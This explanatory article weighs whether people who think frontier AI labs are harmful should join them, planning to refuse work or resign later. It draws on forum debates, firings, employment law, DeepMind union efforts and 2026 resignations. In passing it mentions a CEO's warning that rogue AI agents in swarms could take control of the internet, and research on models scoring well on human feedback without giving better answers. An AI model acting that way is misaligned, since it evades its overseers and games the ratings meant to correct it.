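# Joining a frontier AI developer with the intention of refusing harmful work or leaving later

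## What is the plan, and where does the argument for it come from?

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Some people believe that these companies do serious harm, and a few of them have thought of joining one anyway, intending to refuse harmful tasks or leave later. Versions of the idea have circulated for years on internet forums about the risks of AI. The idea came up again in September 2026, after a post on one of those forums, LessWrong, urged people who already work at the companies to refuse bad work and wait for the company to fire them. One reader asked whether, if that is good advice for employees, it is also a reason to become one.

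### What the companies do, and why people disagree about working there

A developer makes a model by training a very large neural network on an enormous amount of text and other data, using many thousands of specialised chips, until the network predicts the data well. Further training teaches it to answer questions, write software and carry out tasks by itself. The company then tests the model and sells access to it, and the income helps pay for a more powerful one. Researchers and engineers do the training, but the company also employs salespeople, designers, lawyers and security staff.

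Capabilities work mainly makes AI models more powerful, for example by rewriting the training code so that the same chips can train a bigger model. Safety work is meant to make models less dangerous, for example by building tests to catch a model lying to its users. The line between them is blurry. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and further training pushes the model towards the kind of answer they prefer. Researchers widely regard this method as a safety technique, but it has also arguably sped up the whole field, according to *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, a guide by the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours (2023, substantially updated August 2024). Anyone who plans to accept safety work and refuse capabilities work has to decide how to classify the method, and sincere people will disagree.

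The case against taking a job at a frontier AI developer starts from the companies' goal of building AI at least as capable as people across the board. Nobody yet has a reliable method for making such a system do what people intend, which researchers call the alignment problem. Competition rewards developers for moving fast, and nearly every job helps them do so. Even marketing jobs do, because a more successful company can afford to train larger models. The main effect of an ordinary employee's work may therefore be to leave the world less time to prepare. 80,000 Hours considers this simple argument very powerful, though not decisive for every role. Some critics go further and argue that even the companies' safety work mostly provides an excuse for building the next, larger model.

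Many employees of AI developers accept the premise that AI is dangerous. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 percent. Hubinger also said the company does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development.

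Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, described the theory behind staying there: no rival will behave as responsibly, so Anthropic has the best chance of working out how to build very powerful AI safely. Safety researchers also have a practical reason to stay, because they can use stronger models and more computing power inside a developer than they could outside. 80,000 Hours also thinks that one company's good practice can spread to others. Its example is Anthropic's 2023 "responsible scaling policy", a set of safety commitments that seems to have influenced similar documents at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. People with long records of studying AI risk have taken these jobs. Joe Carlsmith, who had led a team at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy that investigated what is at stake in transformative AI, moved to Anthropic and published an account of his intentions there.

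Other employees think the odds of AI killing or disempowering humanity in the next few decades are tiny, and they are glad to speed up a technology they expect to help a great many people.

The plan makes most sense for people who judge the company harmful overall but believe that someone inside it could do some good by refusing the right things or leaving at the right moment. People who think the developer does good on balance don't need the plan, because they can take the job and do it well. It also doesn't suit those who think every task there adds to the harm, since they would have to refuse all the work.

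### The September 2026 post

"Dear God, please do not resign in protest", a post whose author commenters call Kabir, revived the argument. It advises employees to refuse to work on bad things and see whether the company fires them. If no single task is plainly bad but the company as a whole is doing harm, it advises them to refuse all work until the company changes, for instance by stopping its training runs.

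Kabir's main reason is that firing someone for refusing to help make AI more powerful would hurt the company more than a resignation would. Kabir predicts that news of the firing would have more social effect, and colleagues would draw conclusions from it too. The leaders of these companies present themselves as thoughtful and sincere, which is a large part of why talented people work for them. Firing a respected objector without negotiating would risk that reputation, so they would negotiate, and something might change.

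A smaller argument for the plan is that while the objector keeps the job, nobody with less moral courage fills it. Another is that refusing puts the objector at fresh risk every day, which gives outsiders reason to believe the objection is sincere. As for career damage, Kabir thinks too little time remains for résumés to matter. Several commenters doubted that a company would fire the objector, and expected it to keep the person on the payroll but away from important work and decisions.

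One commenter complained that the post never defines a bad task or gives a borderline example. The complaint is fair, as the case of human feedback shows. Another commenter distinguished between telling a manager "I won't work on this" and "I won't work." An employee who declines one task can still earn a salary by doing others, but one who declines every task is on strike, and the company can truthfully say it dismissed someone who had stopped working. Only the narrower refusal makes much sense for a newcomer, because someone who declined everything from the start would never have done the job.

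### The puzzle

Kabir was writing to people who already worked at a frontier AI developer. One commenter, who thinks that working for such a company is probably evil in the typical case, argued that if outsiders should not take these jobs, it would be surprising if an employee who came to agree should do anything but leave. Conversely, if the best thing a dissenting employee can do is stay and refuse harmful work, outsiders who share the dissent seem to have a reason to apply so that they can refuse it too.

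The same commenter suggested a possible answer, that years of service give an employee a credibility no newcomer has. Kabir's reasons do depend on this, since a firing does the most damage when colleagues already respect the person. But a newcomer can acquire credibility. The commenter asked whether people should join, do what they are told for a set number of months to build it up, and then start refusing, but thought that almost nobody would have the resilience to go through with it.

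Counting the harmful work it takes to earn credibility can reconcile the two pieces of advice. A long-serving employee has already done whatever harmful work went into winning colleagues' trust, and resigning will not undo it, so the remaining choice is between refusing from inside and leaving. If, to use invented numbers, a trusted employee's refusal does 10 units of good and a resignation does 4, the employee should stay.

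If an outsider would have to do 5 units of harm to earn the same trust, and the chance of actually refusing later is 30 percent, the expected good is 3 units (30 percent of 10), so the outsider should not join. If the chance is 80 percent, the expected good rises to 8 units, which outweighs the harm. Even this calculation overstates the case for joining, because it leaves out the harm that an employee who never refuses goes on doing after the trial months, and the other work the outsider could have done in those months.

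It is therefore consistent to advise employees to stay and outsiders not to join, and to make an exception for an outsider who already has trust or could earn it easily. A commenter who had joined OpenAI some years earlier seems to have been such an exception, having resolved on the first day to do nothing harmful, including capabilities work. The commenter described the circumstances as unusual: the company's culture was different then, the first manager was very relaxed, and the commenter already had a reputation in machine learning. Someone who arrives with standing does not have to earn it through months of obedience. Another commenter had for years favored joining in order to do only good work, but has mostly given up on the idea, arguing that respectable people who stay give the company cover.

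### Three versions of the plan

An outsider who still wants to join can choose from three versions of the plan. Marta, an invented applicant, is a software engineer who believes that the race between developers may end in catastrophe. A developer offers her a job on a team that tests new models. Some of the tests are meant to detect dangerous behaviour. The training staff use others to learn which changes make a model stronger, and Marta considers work on those tests harmful.

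**Refusal from the start** means joining with the intention of declining harmful tasks from the first day. Suppose that in Marta's second week her manager asks for a test that will help tune the next training run, and she refuses and explains why. She has done no harmful work, but she also has no track record at the company, and her manager may give the task to a colleague.

**Delayed refusal** means joining, doing the assigned work to gain standing, and refusing harmful tasks only later. In this case, Marta builds the test and many others like it. After a year, her colleagues ask for her opinion before making decisions. In the thirteenth month she refuses, and people notice. But by then her tests have helped to make a stronger model, and the plan has depended on her goals not changing during that time.

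**A planned exit** means joining with the intention of leaving later, at a set time, on a set condition or after a change of heart. Marta need not refuse anything in the meantime. She may give herself two years. She may write down an exit condition, an event she has decided in advance to leave over, such as the release of a model that failed the company's own safety tests. Or she may expect that working at the company will one day convince her that she cannot go on, though nothing has yet, and plan to resign publicly when that happens. This last plan is odd because she would be planning to become convinced of something she doesn't yet believe, and it is hard to see how she could do that without some self-deception.

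The versions can overlap. Marta could refuse harmful tasks from the first day and also have a written exit condition. All of the versions require more of her than the advice from 80,000 Hours, which tells people who take such jobs to stay vigilant and to be actually willing to leave if they come to think the work is harmful. Someone can be willing to leave without ever having decided what would make them go. Under any of the versions, Marta could tell the company about her intention at her interview or keep it to herself.

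### Secretly doing bad work is a different act

When Marta refuses a task, her manager knows it is undone and who refused it, and can argue with her, reassign the work or dismiss her. When she resigns, the company knows she has left. But an employee who pretends to work hard while working badly deceives the manager, and the tactic works only as long as the manager believes the pretence.

Forum discussions often move between open refusal and covert obstruction. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people trying to work out how to do the most good, paulb suggested that employees of frontier developers consider "quiet quitting", which meant staying until the company fires them and doing their best to stop progress, covertly if possible. A reply pointed paulb to Kabir's post and argued instead for open protest and refusal, as a way to shift the company's culture from inside. People elsewhere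 have proposed ignoring bugs or giving the hardest parts of a project to the weakest members of the team.

Slow work of this kind might delay a model, but it cannot do what Kabir wants from refusal, because colleagues can't consider or copy an objection they don't know about. If the employer finds out, people will see someone who took a very large salary and only pretended to earn it, and the next person who objects openly will find it harder to convince anyone. A bug that an employee chooses to ignore may also be in the code that monitors a model for dangerous behaviour.

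## What happens to an employee who refuses?

When an employee openly refuses a task, the manager can let the refusal stand, transfer the person, keep them on the payroll but away from anything important, or move to dismiss them, either for the refusal or later on other grounds. The choice depends largely on the downsides of each response, which Kabir and the commenters disagreed about.

### Accommodation and reassignment

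The company's easiest response is usually to give the task to someone else, in which case the employee keeps the job and the salary. The company loses a little of one person's time, or much more if nobody else on the team has the skill, and colleagues may ask for exemptions too.

The closest precedent is the case of Leo Gao, the commenter who resolved on his first day at OpenAI to do nothing harmful. He later turned his rule into a proposed pledge for safety staff at AI developers. Signatories would promise to do no capabilities work and to judge for themselves that a project is good on balance before taking it on, even if the company calls it safety work. They would also keep in touch with outsiders willing to criticise their ideas. Gao has never formally taken the pledge, but he says he has roughly followed it during his five years at OpenAI.

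The pledge excludes much of what many people would call safety work. Gao says it would have barred him from directly improving reinforcement learning from human feedback, and from work on making assistants "helpful, honest and harmless". It would also have ruled out work on the model spec, the document in which OpenAI describes how its models should behave. He had many opportunities to do such work and says he took none. The closest he came was studying how models learn to score well on human feedback without giving better answers, and he deliberately did not try to improve the method.

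Gao lists the company's culture at the time, a relaxed first manager and his existing reputation as unusual circumstances. A new applicant controls none of these, except possibly the last. Gao also doesn't describe a manager ordering him to do something and then backing down. He writes of opportunities, which suggests that he could mostly avoid the work he objected to. His case is good evidence that a developer will employ someone on these terms, but weaker evidence of how the company would react if a refusal held up something it badly wanted. The pledge also warns that employees who refuse capabilities work may be giving up an easier way to win promotion and colleagues' respect.

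An employer can go further than reassigning the task and move the employee to another project. Microsoft publicly offered this in October 2018, when some employees objected to its bid for a large Pentagon cloud contract. Brad Smith, the company's president, said Microsoft would keep selling technology to the military, but employees who preferred a different project could look for one inside the company. Under a policy like this, the employer has to do some retraining, but the disputed project gets a team of people who don't mind working on it.

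The employee may lose more than the company does. Suppose Marta's manager moves her from testing new models to building software for the billing department. Nobody asks her to do anything she considers harmful, but she no longer sees test results, and colleagues stop asking her whether a model is ready for release. If she had planned to resign when a model failed a safety test, she might not find out that one had.

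### Sidelining

A sidelined employee keeps their job but has very little influence on the company's decisions. One commenter on Kabir's post expected developers to move objectors into undemanding positions and wait for a mistake that would make dismissal look reasonable. Another guessed that the company usually wouldn't fire someone for refusing capabilities work, since it would gain nothing by creating a martyr. The company might be happy to keep an employee who was still doing useful safety research.

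The company pays a salary for less work than it hoped for, but even a million dollars a year is small beside the cost of training a frontier model. The employee loses influence and, probably, peace of mind. A commenter who liked Kabir's advice warned anyone following it to expect some stressful months in which managers would pressure them, rumours would spread among colleagues, and their achievements would be played down.

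Outsiders can rarely confirm that an employee has been sidelined, because there is no dismissal letter and managers reorganise teams for many reasons. The best-known allegations at a large technology company came from two organisers of the November 2018 walkout at Google, in which about 20,000 employees protested against the company's handling of sexual harassment. Claire Stapleton said her manager told her she would lose half the people reporting to her. Meredith Whittaker said Google told her to give up her work on AI ethics if she wanted to stay. Google denied retaliating against either of them, and both left in 2019. They had led a protest rather than refused a task, but a manager could use the same methods against an employee who refuses one.

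### Dismissal

Timnit Gebru's departure from Google in December 2020 comes close to a dismissal for refusing. Gebru co-led Google's AI ethics team and had written a paper with colleagues on the risks of large language models. Managers told her to withdraw it or remove the Google employees' names. She refused to do either without an explanation, and wrote that if Google could not meet her conditions, she would agree on a date to leave. Google replied that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately. Gebru says Google fired her. An employee who says they will leave unless the company meets their conditions gives it the chance to treat that as a resignation.

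Thousands of Google employees and outside academics signed a letter protesting the company's treatment of Gebru, and Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, apologised to staff for the doubts the episode had raised. Two months later Google fired Gebru's co-lead, Margaret Mitchell, who had been searching her own email for evidence of how the company had treated Gebru. Google said it fired Mitchell for moving confidential files out of the company.

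OpenAI also fired two safety researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, in April 2024 for alleged leaks, as Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*. The blogger thezvi summarised Aschenbrenner's account in *OpenAI #8*. Aschenbrenner says he had refused to sign the staff letter calling on OpenAI's board to resign and had written a memo criticising the company's security. He gave the memo to the board after a serious security incident, and the company reprimanded him for it. By his account, OpenAI then looked for a reason to fire him and settled on a leak that contained nothing confidential. thezvi warned that this was only one side of the story, and OpenAI later said that Aschenbrenner's security concerns had not led to his departure.

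OpenAI dismissed three more safety employees around the start of October 2026. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on its investigation of the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Jasmine Wang managed a safety programme. OpenAI said that they had mishandled sensitive information and that their dismissal was unrelated to their raising safety concerns, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). It has not published the details. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) describes the three employees' own accounts. Korbak said that talking to METR, the outside organisation auditing the incident, was his job, and that the company told him, only verbally, that the problem was the way he had communicated with it.

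Wang said the company's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a joint letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, says she had been using that access for recruiting, with permission. When she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove it, but it didn't. According to the letter, she later opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes. Balesni had been discussing possible safety commitments with people at other companies. He says he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing anything.

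None of the three had refused a task, so their dismissal is not a precedent for Marta. But if their account is accurate, it shows how easily an employer can find grounds to fire someone. Safety staff handle confidential material every day, often under rules that are still changing, and an objector who has done the job for a year will probably have broken one of them. The company also chooses when to fire them. Korbak says a security guard took his badge and walked him out of the building. Someone who resigns can prepare a statement and decide when to release it.

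Kabir is right that dismissals can hurt a company. The three researchers wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak, and a developer that competes for scarce researchers has reason to worry about that. But Google and OpenAI both went ahead with dismissals more than once. The headline Kabir imagines, about a frontier developer firing someone for refusing to help with capabilities work, does not seem to have appeared yet. That may be because few people have refused openly, or because managers gave those who did other work. Fear of bad publicity seems to affect the reason a company gives for a dismissal more than whether the person keeps the job. An employee whose plan depends on being fired for the refusal is therefore relying on the company to choose the option that would embarrass it most.

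### Refusing a task and joining a protest

Employers treat refusals and protests differently, although news stories often group them together. An employee who refuses declines assigned work, while a protester tries to change what the company does and may have no part in the disputed work.

Google employees both protested and refused work in 2018. About 4,000 signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with the company's AI, and Google did not renew the contract, according to The Next Web's *In 2018, 4,000 Google employees killed a Pentagon contract*. Bloomberg reported that June that, earlier in the year, managers had asked a group of engineers in the cloud division to build an "air gap", a security feature that physically separates a customer's computers from other networks. Google needed it to compete for sensitive military contracts. The engineers,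 whom colleagues called the Group of Nine, refused, and a senior executive postponed the work.

Bloomberg reported no dismissals. The engineers were influential, there were several of them, and Google could not easily build the feature without people with their skills. But the delay was temporary, and Google now sells an air-gapped version of its cloud to military and intelligence customers.

The protesters of 2024 fared much worse. In March a Google Cloud engineer, Eddie Hatfield, interrupted a talk in New York by the head of Google's business in Israel, shouting that he refused to build technology for genocide or surveillance. Google fired him for disrupting a company event rather than for his stated refusal. In April employees held sit-ins at offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California, against Project Nimbus, a contract to supply cloud computing to the Israeli government. Police arrested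 nine people. Google fired 28 employees the next day and more the following week, about 50 in all by the organisers' count. Google said those it fired had taken over office space and stopped colleagues from working, but some of them said they had not disrupted anything.

The two years differ in too many other ways for us to conclude that refusing is safe and protesting is dangerous. The engineers of 2018 were unusually hard to replace, and Google has become much more eager to do military work since then. In February 2025 its parent company dropped a pledge not to use AI for weapons. Still, a quiet refusal gives an employer fewer grounds for discipline than a sit-in does, because it doesn't physically obstruct anyone.

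*Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) describes Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on routing power through electrical grids. The day after Google announced a classified AI contract with the Pentagon in April 2026, she stopped working, using sick leave and holiday. She resigned in October. Nobody had assigned her military work, so she had none to refuse. Many employees of a large company are in the same position, so someone who joins planning to refuse harmful tasks may never be assigned one.

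### What the law protects

Most American employees work "at will", which means the employer can dismiss them at any time, without notice, for any reason the law does not forbid. Refusing an assigned, lawful task is insubordination, and an employer may fire someone for it. If the employee had applied while concealing an intention to refuse some work, the employer could cite that too.

California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, makes an exception. Section 1102.5(c) of its Labor Code forbids employers to retaliate against an employee for refusing to take part in an activity that would violate a state or federal statute, or a local, state or federal regulation. If Marta's manager told her to falsify a legally required report, the company could not lawfully punish her for refusing.

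In *Nejadian v. County of Los Angeles* (2019), a California appeal court held that an employee relying on this provision must show that the activity she refused to join would actually have broken a law or regulation. The neighbouring provision on reporting protects an employee who merely had reasonable cause to believe that the information disclosed a violation. Under California law, once an employee shows that a protected refusal contributed to her dismissal, the employer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway for a legitimate reason. That would make it harder to use a charge of mishandled files as a pretext, but only if the law protected the refusal.

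SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, took effect in January 2026. It protects some whistleblowers but does not give employees a right to refuse work. The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so a salesperson or an ordinary software engineer would fall outside it. A developer may not retaliate against these employees for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company about a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of SB 53. A risk counts as catastrophic only if it involves more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident.

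SB 53 may help objectors indirectly. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and it forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. A manager who tells Marta to help release a model in breach of the framework may therefore be asking her to take part in violating a state statute, and section 1102.5(c) would then protect her refusal. No court appears to have tested this argument. The argument's value also depends on what the company chose to put in its framework.

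Most of the work that critics of these companies call harmful breaks no law. It is legal to train a larger model, make it better at writing software, and sell it to an army. In 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter about the confidentiality agreements that kept them from voicing concerns, as described in Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*. They wrote that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. The same gap affects employees who refuse work. Marta objects to a test that will help tune a stronger model, but the test is lawful.

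Religious belief is a partial exception in the United States. Federal law requires employers to accommodate it unless doing so would impose substantial costs on the business. The law can also cover moral convictions that play the same role in someone's life as a religion, so it might protect a pacifist, but probably not someone who refuses because of a forecast about AI.

British law protects secular beliefs more broadly. The Equality Act 2010 forbids employers to discriminate because of a philosophical belief. This protection applies from the first day of a job, whereas an employee who refuses in the second week usually cannot rely on ordinary protection against unfair dismissal. In *Grainger plc v Nicholson* (2009), an appeal tribunal accepted that belief in man-made climate change, and in a moral duty to act on it, could qualify. The belief must be genuine, serious and coherent, concern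 a weighty aspect of human life, and be worthy of respect in a democratic society. It must also be more than an opinion based on the information currently available. A conviction that one must never help to build weapons would probably qualify. An estimate that AI has a 20 percent chance of killing everyone looks more like an opinion, although belief in a moral duty based on that estimate might be more likely to qualify.

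Even a protected belief does not give an employee a general right to refuse work. Lillian Ladele, a registrar in London, declined on religious grounds to conduct civil partnerships for same-sex couples. The Court of Appeal ruled against her in 2009 because her employer was entitled to require all its registrars to provide the service equally. An AI developer would need a different justification, and a tribunal would ask whether its response to the refusal was proportionate. The developer would find that response harder to defend if a willing colleague could easily have done the task.

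### The demand for a right to refuse at Google DeepMind

Some Google DeepMind employees in London are trying to unionise. Steinhorn (2026) reported in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that they want a collective agreement allowing staff to decline certain projects for ethical reasons. Their main concern is technology that would let armies automate killing or help governments conduct surveillance. Under such an agreement, the employer would have consented to these refusals in advance, so objectors would no longer have to rely on a relaxed manager or their own fame.

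Management has replied, with some justification, that the union could bargain only over pay, hours and holidays. When a British employer does not recognise a union voluntarily, the legal procedure that can force it to do so covers only those subjects, unless the two sides agree to add others. Unite the Union's *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK* asks staff to support bargaining on the same three subjects. If the unions win, Google will have to negotiate on those, but it could still decline to discuss a right to refuse. The employees would then have to rely on being hard to replace. Steinhorn found that DeepMind worries a great deal about losing researchers and has not laid anyone off in years.

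The campaign has moved slowly. In May 2026, The Next Web reported that 98 percent had voted to unionise, but a company spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that there had been no vote to unionise. Both statements can be true because employees had organised the vote themselves and it had no legal force. Google then declined to recognise the union voluntarily and offered talks through a state-backed conciliation service, according to Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026).

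The talks produced no agreement. On 12 November the two unions, Unite and the Communication Workers Union, applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the public body that decides such disputes, to confirm that they had enough support for a formal ballot. A union official said that management had treated the matter as a box-ticking exercise. According to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), Google DeepMind said it had acted in good faith throughout. In early December the employees were still waiting to vote, and nobody had announced a date.

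## What can a newcomer's refusal achieve?

DeepMind's employees can press for a right to refuse because Google would struggle to replace them. Most newcomers are much easier to replace, so anyone who joins in order to refuse needs to know what good refusing would do. Kabir and the commenters mention several possibilities. A refusal might hold up the work, embolden colleagues or embarrass managers who want to look principled. It also keeps a critic inside the company, where they can learn things, and the risk they run may convince outsiders that the critic is sincere.

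### Holding up the work

A refusal delays a task for as long as the company needs to find and train a replacement. Suppose Marta refuses to build a test that would take three weeks. In her second week at the company, she has no special knowledge of the work, so a colleague can take over and the developer loses a few days. By her thirteenth month, she may be the only person who understands the code that runs all the team's tests, and a replacement might need two months to learn it. But she would have gained that knowledge by building the tests she objects to.

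Someone who arrives with a rare skill avoids this problem. Such people are uncommon, though, and a company that hires one usually has a particular job in mind.

Alex Turner, a research scientist who tried to stop a military contract at Google DeepMind, considered organising a mass resignation but decided against it. In *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), he explains that he didn't think Google would care about losing 100 random research engineers, because the teams depend on a few stars who are hard to replace. That is one employee's guess, but it fits the experience of the Group of Nine, who could delay the air gap in 2018 because so few people knew how to build it.

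### Colleagues and managers

Some employees keep their doubts to themselves because they think nobody shares them. An open objection can show them that others do. In February 2026, Turner posted a message in a DeepMind discussion channel against letting the Pentagon use Google's AI for any lawful purpose, and more than 125 people responded with a heart. He noted who they were and wrote to them privately. Within a day or two, about 250 employees had signed a petition.

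Colleagues learn more from a veteran's refusal than from a newcomer's. When someone stops doing a kind of work they have done for years, colleagues will want to know what changed. If Marta refuses in her second week, they learn only that the company has hired someone with strong views, and they may wonder why she took the job. She can still show them that an employee can refuse a task and keep their salary, and some may care more about that than about her reasons.

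Kabir expects managers to negotiate with an objector because they want to seem thoughtful. The pressure to negotiate should be greatest when a respected employee can point to a promise the company is about to break. A manager can dismiss a newcomer's refusal as a hiring mistake without looking unprincipled. Companies can also withdraw promises. Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, co-wrote the February 2025 post that removed the bans on weapons and surveillance from Google's AI principles, and later said nothing had changed about them. Turner pointed out the contradiction to his colleagues on his last day. Many said they were disappointed, but Google had already signed the contract.

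### Knowledge and sacrifice

An insider can raise a specific problem before the company makes a decision and, as far as confidentiality allows, tell outsiders later what the company is like. Long service helps with raising problems, since veterans know which meetings matter and what the company tried before. It matters less for informing outsiders, because a newcomer can find out within weeks how frightened the senior researchers are in private. If she refuses work and her manager responds by sidelining her, however, she may lose access to such information.

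Outsiders often judge an objector's sincerity by what they give up. Kabir's example is Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement that would have restricted what he could say about the company, although he expected the refusal to cost him a great deal of money. Kabir argues that someone who keeps refusing from inside makes an even greater sacrifice, because they risk their job every day. But the public can't see that risk as easily as the very large salary the refuser still draws.

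A newcomer's refusal is a weaker sign of conviction because they have less to give up, having earned no promotions and perhaps no shares. It can be weakened further if it emerges that they joined intending to refuse, because people will say that they never expected to keep the career they are sacrificing. Nobody can say that about a veteran who changed their mind after ten years.

### The temptation to wait

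Veterans have the advantage in almost all these respects, which seems to favor waiting over refusing in the second week. But the argument for waiting is just as strong after a year as it was at the start. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each extra month adds one unit to the good Marta's refusal would do, while her work that month does half a unit of harm. Waiting another month always seems better by half a unit, so she never refuses, and her work keeps doing harm without the good her refusal would have done. To avoid this, she has to set a date in advance or notice when her standing has stopped growing.

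She might also be wrong that she needs standing. Standing matters a lot for delaying work and influencing managers, but less for telling the public what people inside the companies believe. The best-known resignation of 2026 came from someone who had been at his company for four months.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon, who was 27, worked on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of data. He resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and announced it that evening in seven posts on X. He wrote that he had spent three years on this research at OpenAI and Anthropic, and that neither company was acting responsibly. He said both were racing towards AI that could improve itself and "gambling with our lives". He wrote that OpenAI's staff had not grasped what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had but were racing anyway.

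Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) also quoted his statement that executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but admit their fear in private. He suggested that a solution might require a temporary ban on making models more capable. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026), he called on other employees to rethink their work.

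Coxon had prepared the announcement. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) notes that the Wall Street Journal published an exclusive article quoting him 18 minutes before his first post appeared. Three accounts that cover AI policy shared the posts within 15 minutes. Critics treated this as suspicious, but paddo replied that anyone leaving with a message would do the same. One commenter on Kabir's post recommended that future resigners also give a newspaper the story first, because newspapers are much less interested in a story that everyone else can already write.

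The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC7 Los Angeles, and by 13 September the first one had 169 million views. Earlier resignations had drawn far less attention. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's work on aligning superintelligence, wrote a very similar post when he left in May 2024 that got 6.1 million views. When Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, the announcement got about a million.

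Coxon was less senior than Leike, so rank can't explain the difference. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, attributes much of it to timing. Public opinion had turned against data centres earlier in the year, and in one recent survey 64 percent of respondents said that building them rapidly was not a good thing. Lichtenberg adds that a belief can spread through repetition whether or not it is true, so Coxon's huge audience does not make his warning more credible than Sharma's. If timing mattered that much, the next person to resign can't count on a similar audience.

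The replies from people who still worked at the companies made the episode unusual. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, wrote that Coxon was correct. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, stressed that he was speaking only for himself. Nolan reported Marks's view that more senior employees are more concerned, and that researchers have no reliable way to align these systems, only methods that nudge them towards better behaviour. A third Anthropic researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that extreme caution was needed at that moment.

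These replies support both sides of the argument about leaving. Coxon's resignation prompted his former colleagues to speak, but their statements were newsworthy because they still worked there. If they had all resigned years earlier, nobody inside could have confirmed his account.

Coxon had no scandal to reveal. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, though he feared that the pressure to race would lead it to cut corners. He left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, though he still held shares in OpenAI. Giving up the Anthropic shares made him more credible, but his credibility also rested on his years at OpenAI. He had spent those years making models more capable, although ABC News' *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026)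 introduced him as a former safety researcher. His case is encouraging evidence for a planned exit, but much weaker evidence about refusing from the start, because he had done the work on capabilities.

Politicians responded within two days. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". Bernie Sanders was already working on a bill to pause AI development when Coxon resigned. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence. Rozen, writing for Reuters, found that the reaction in Washington was broader than after earlier warnings from AI company staff and included some lawmakers who don't often speak forcefully in these debates.

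Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay on 12 September calling for the industry to pace itself. He warned in it that rogue agents working in swarms might control the internet, perhaps within six months, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns*. The next day he told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. But Coxon had suggested roughly a halt to training, and Amodei had written in his essay that pacing did not mean that. paddo concluded that Amodei had given up nothing by agreeing and that his agreement had changed nothing. That seems too harsh, since critics can now hold Amodei to his public call for a slower pace.

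The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* reported that the United States and China began a dialogue on AI later in September, and that six AI companies had signed an accord with the White House by mid-October. The public alarm may have contributed to both, but no evidence shows that Coxon caused either. By early December there was still no ban on improving AI models, and both of his former employers were still improving theirs.

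### Sofia Liguori's resignation

Sofia Liguori tried withholding her labour before she resigned from Google DeepMind in October 2026. She objected to what the company was already doing, above all its contracts with the American and Israeli militaries, rather than to what AI might do in future. But stopping her work on power grids delayed a project she had hoped would do good, while the military contracts went ahead.

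Any influence she had came from speaking out. Biddle reported that she sent colleagues a letter urging them to "stay human" and saying she no longer believed their technology would benefit society overall. She had joined what she thought of as a dream company and began to question her role there after learning of its work for Israel. The letter gets much of its force from that change of mind, which readers can follow, and someone who had planned all along to leave could not honestly write the same letter.

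### Alex Turner's campaign inside Google

Turner did have standing at DeepMind, and he used it in a campaign that lasted about three months. He began in January 2026, after federal officers killed Renée Good and Alex Pretti and he learned that Google sold cloud services to the immigration agencies. He soon widened the campaign to cover a possible contract that would let the Pentagon use Google's AI for "all lawful use", with no ban on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance.

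Turner looked for one person whom Google could not risk losing, and settled on Jeff Dean, its chief scientist and one of the leaders of its Gemini models. In 2018 Dean had signed a pledge never to support lethal autonomous weapons. Turner wrote to him on 9 February. Dean suggested emailing the chief executives of Google, Google DeepMind and Google Cloud. None answered, but Dean agreed to have lunch in March.

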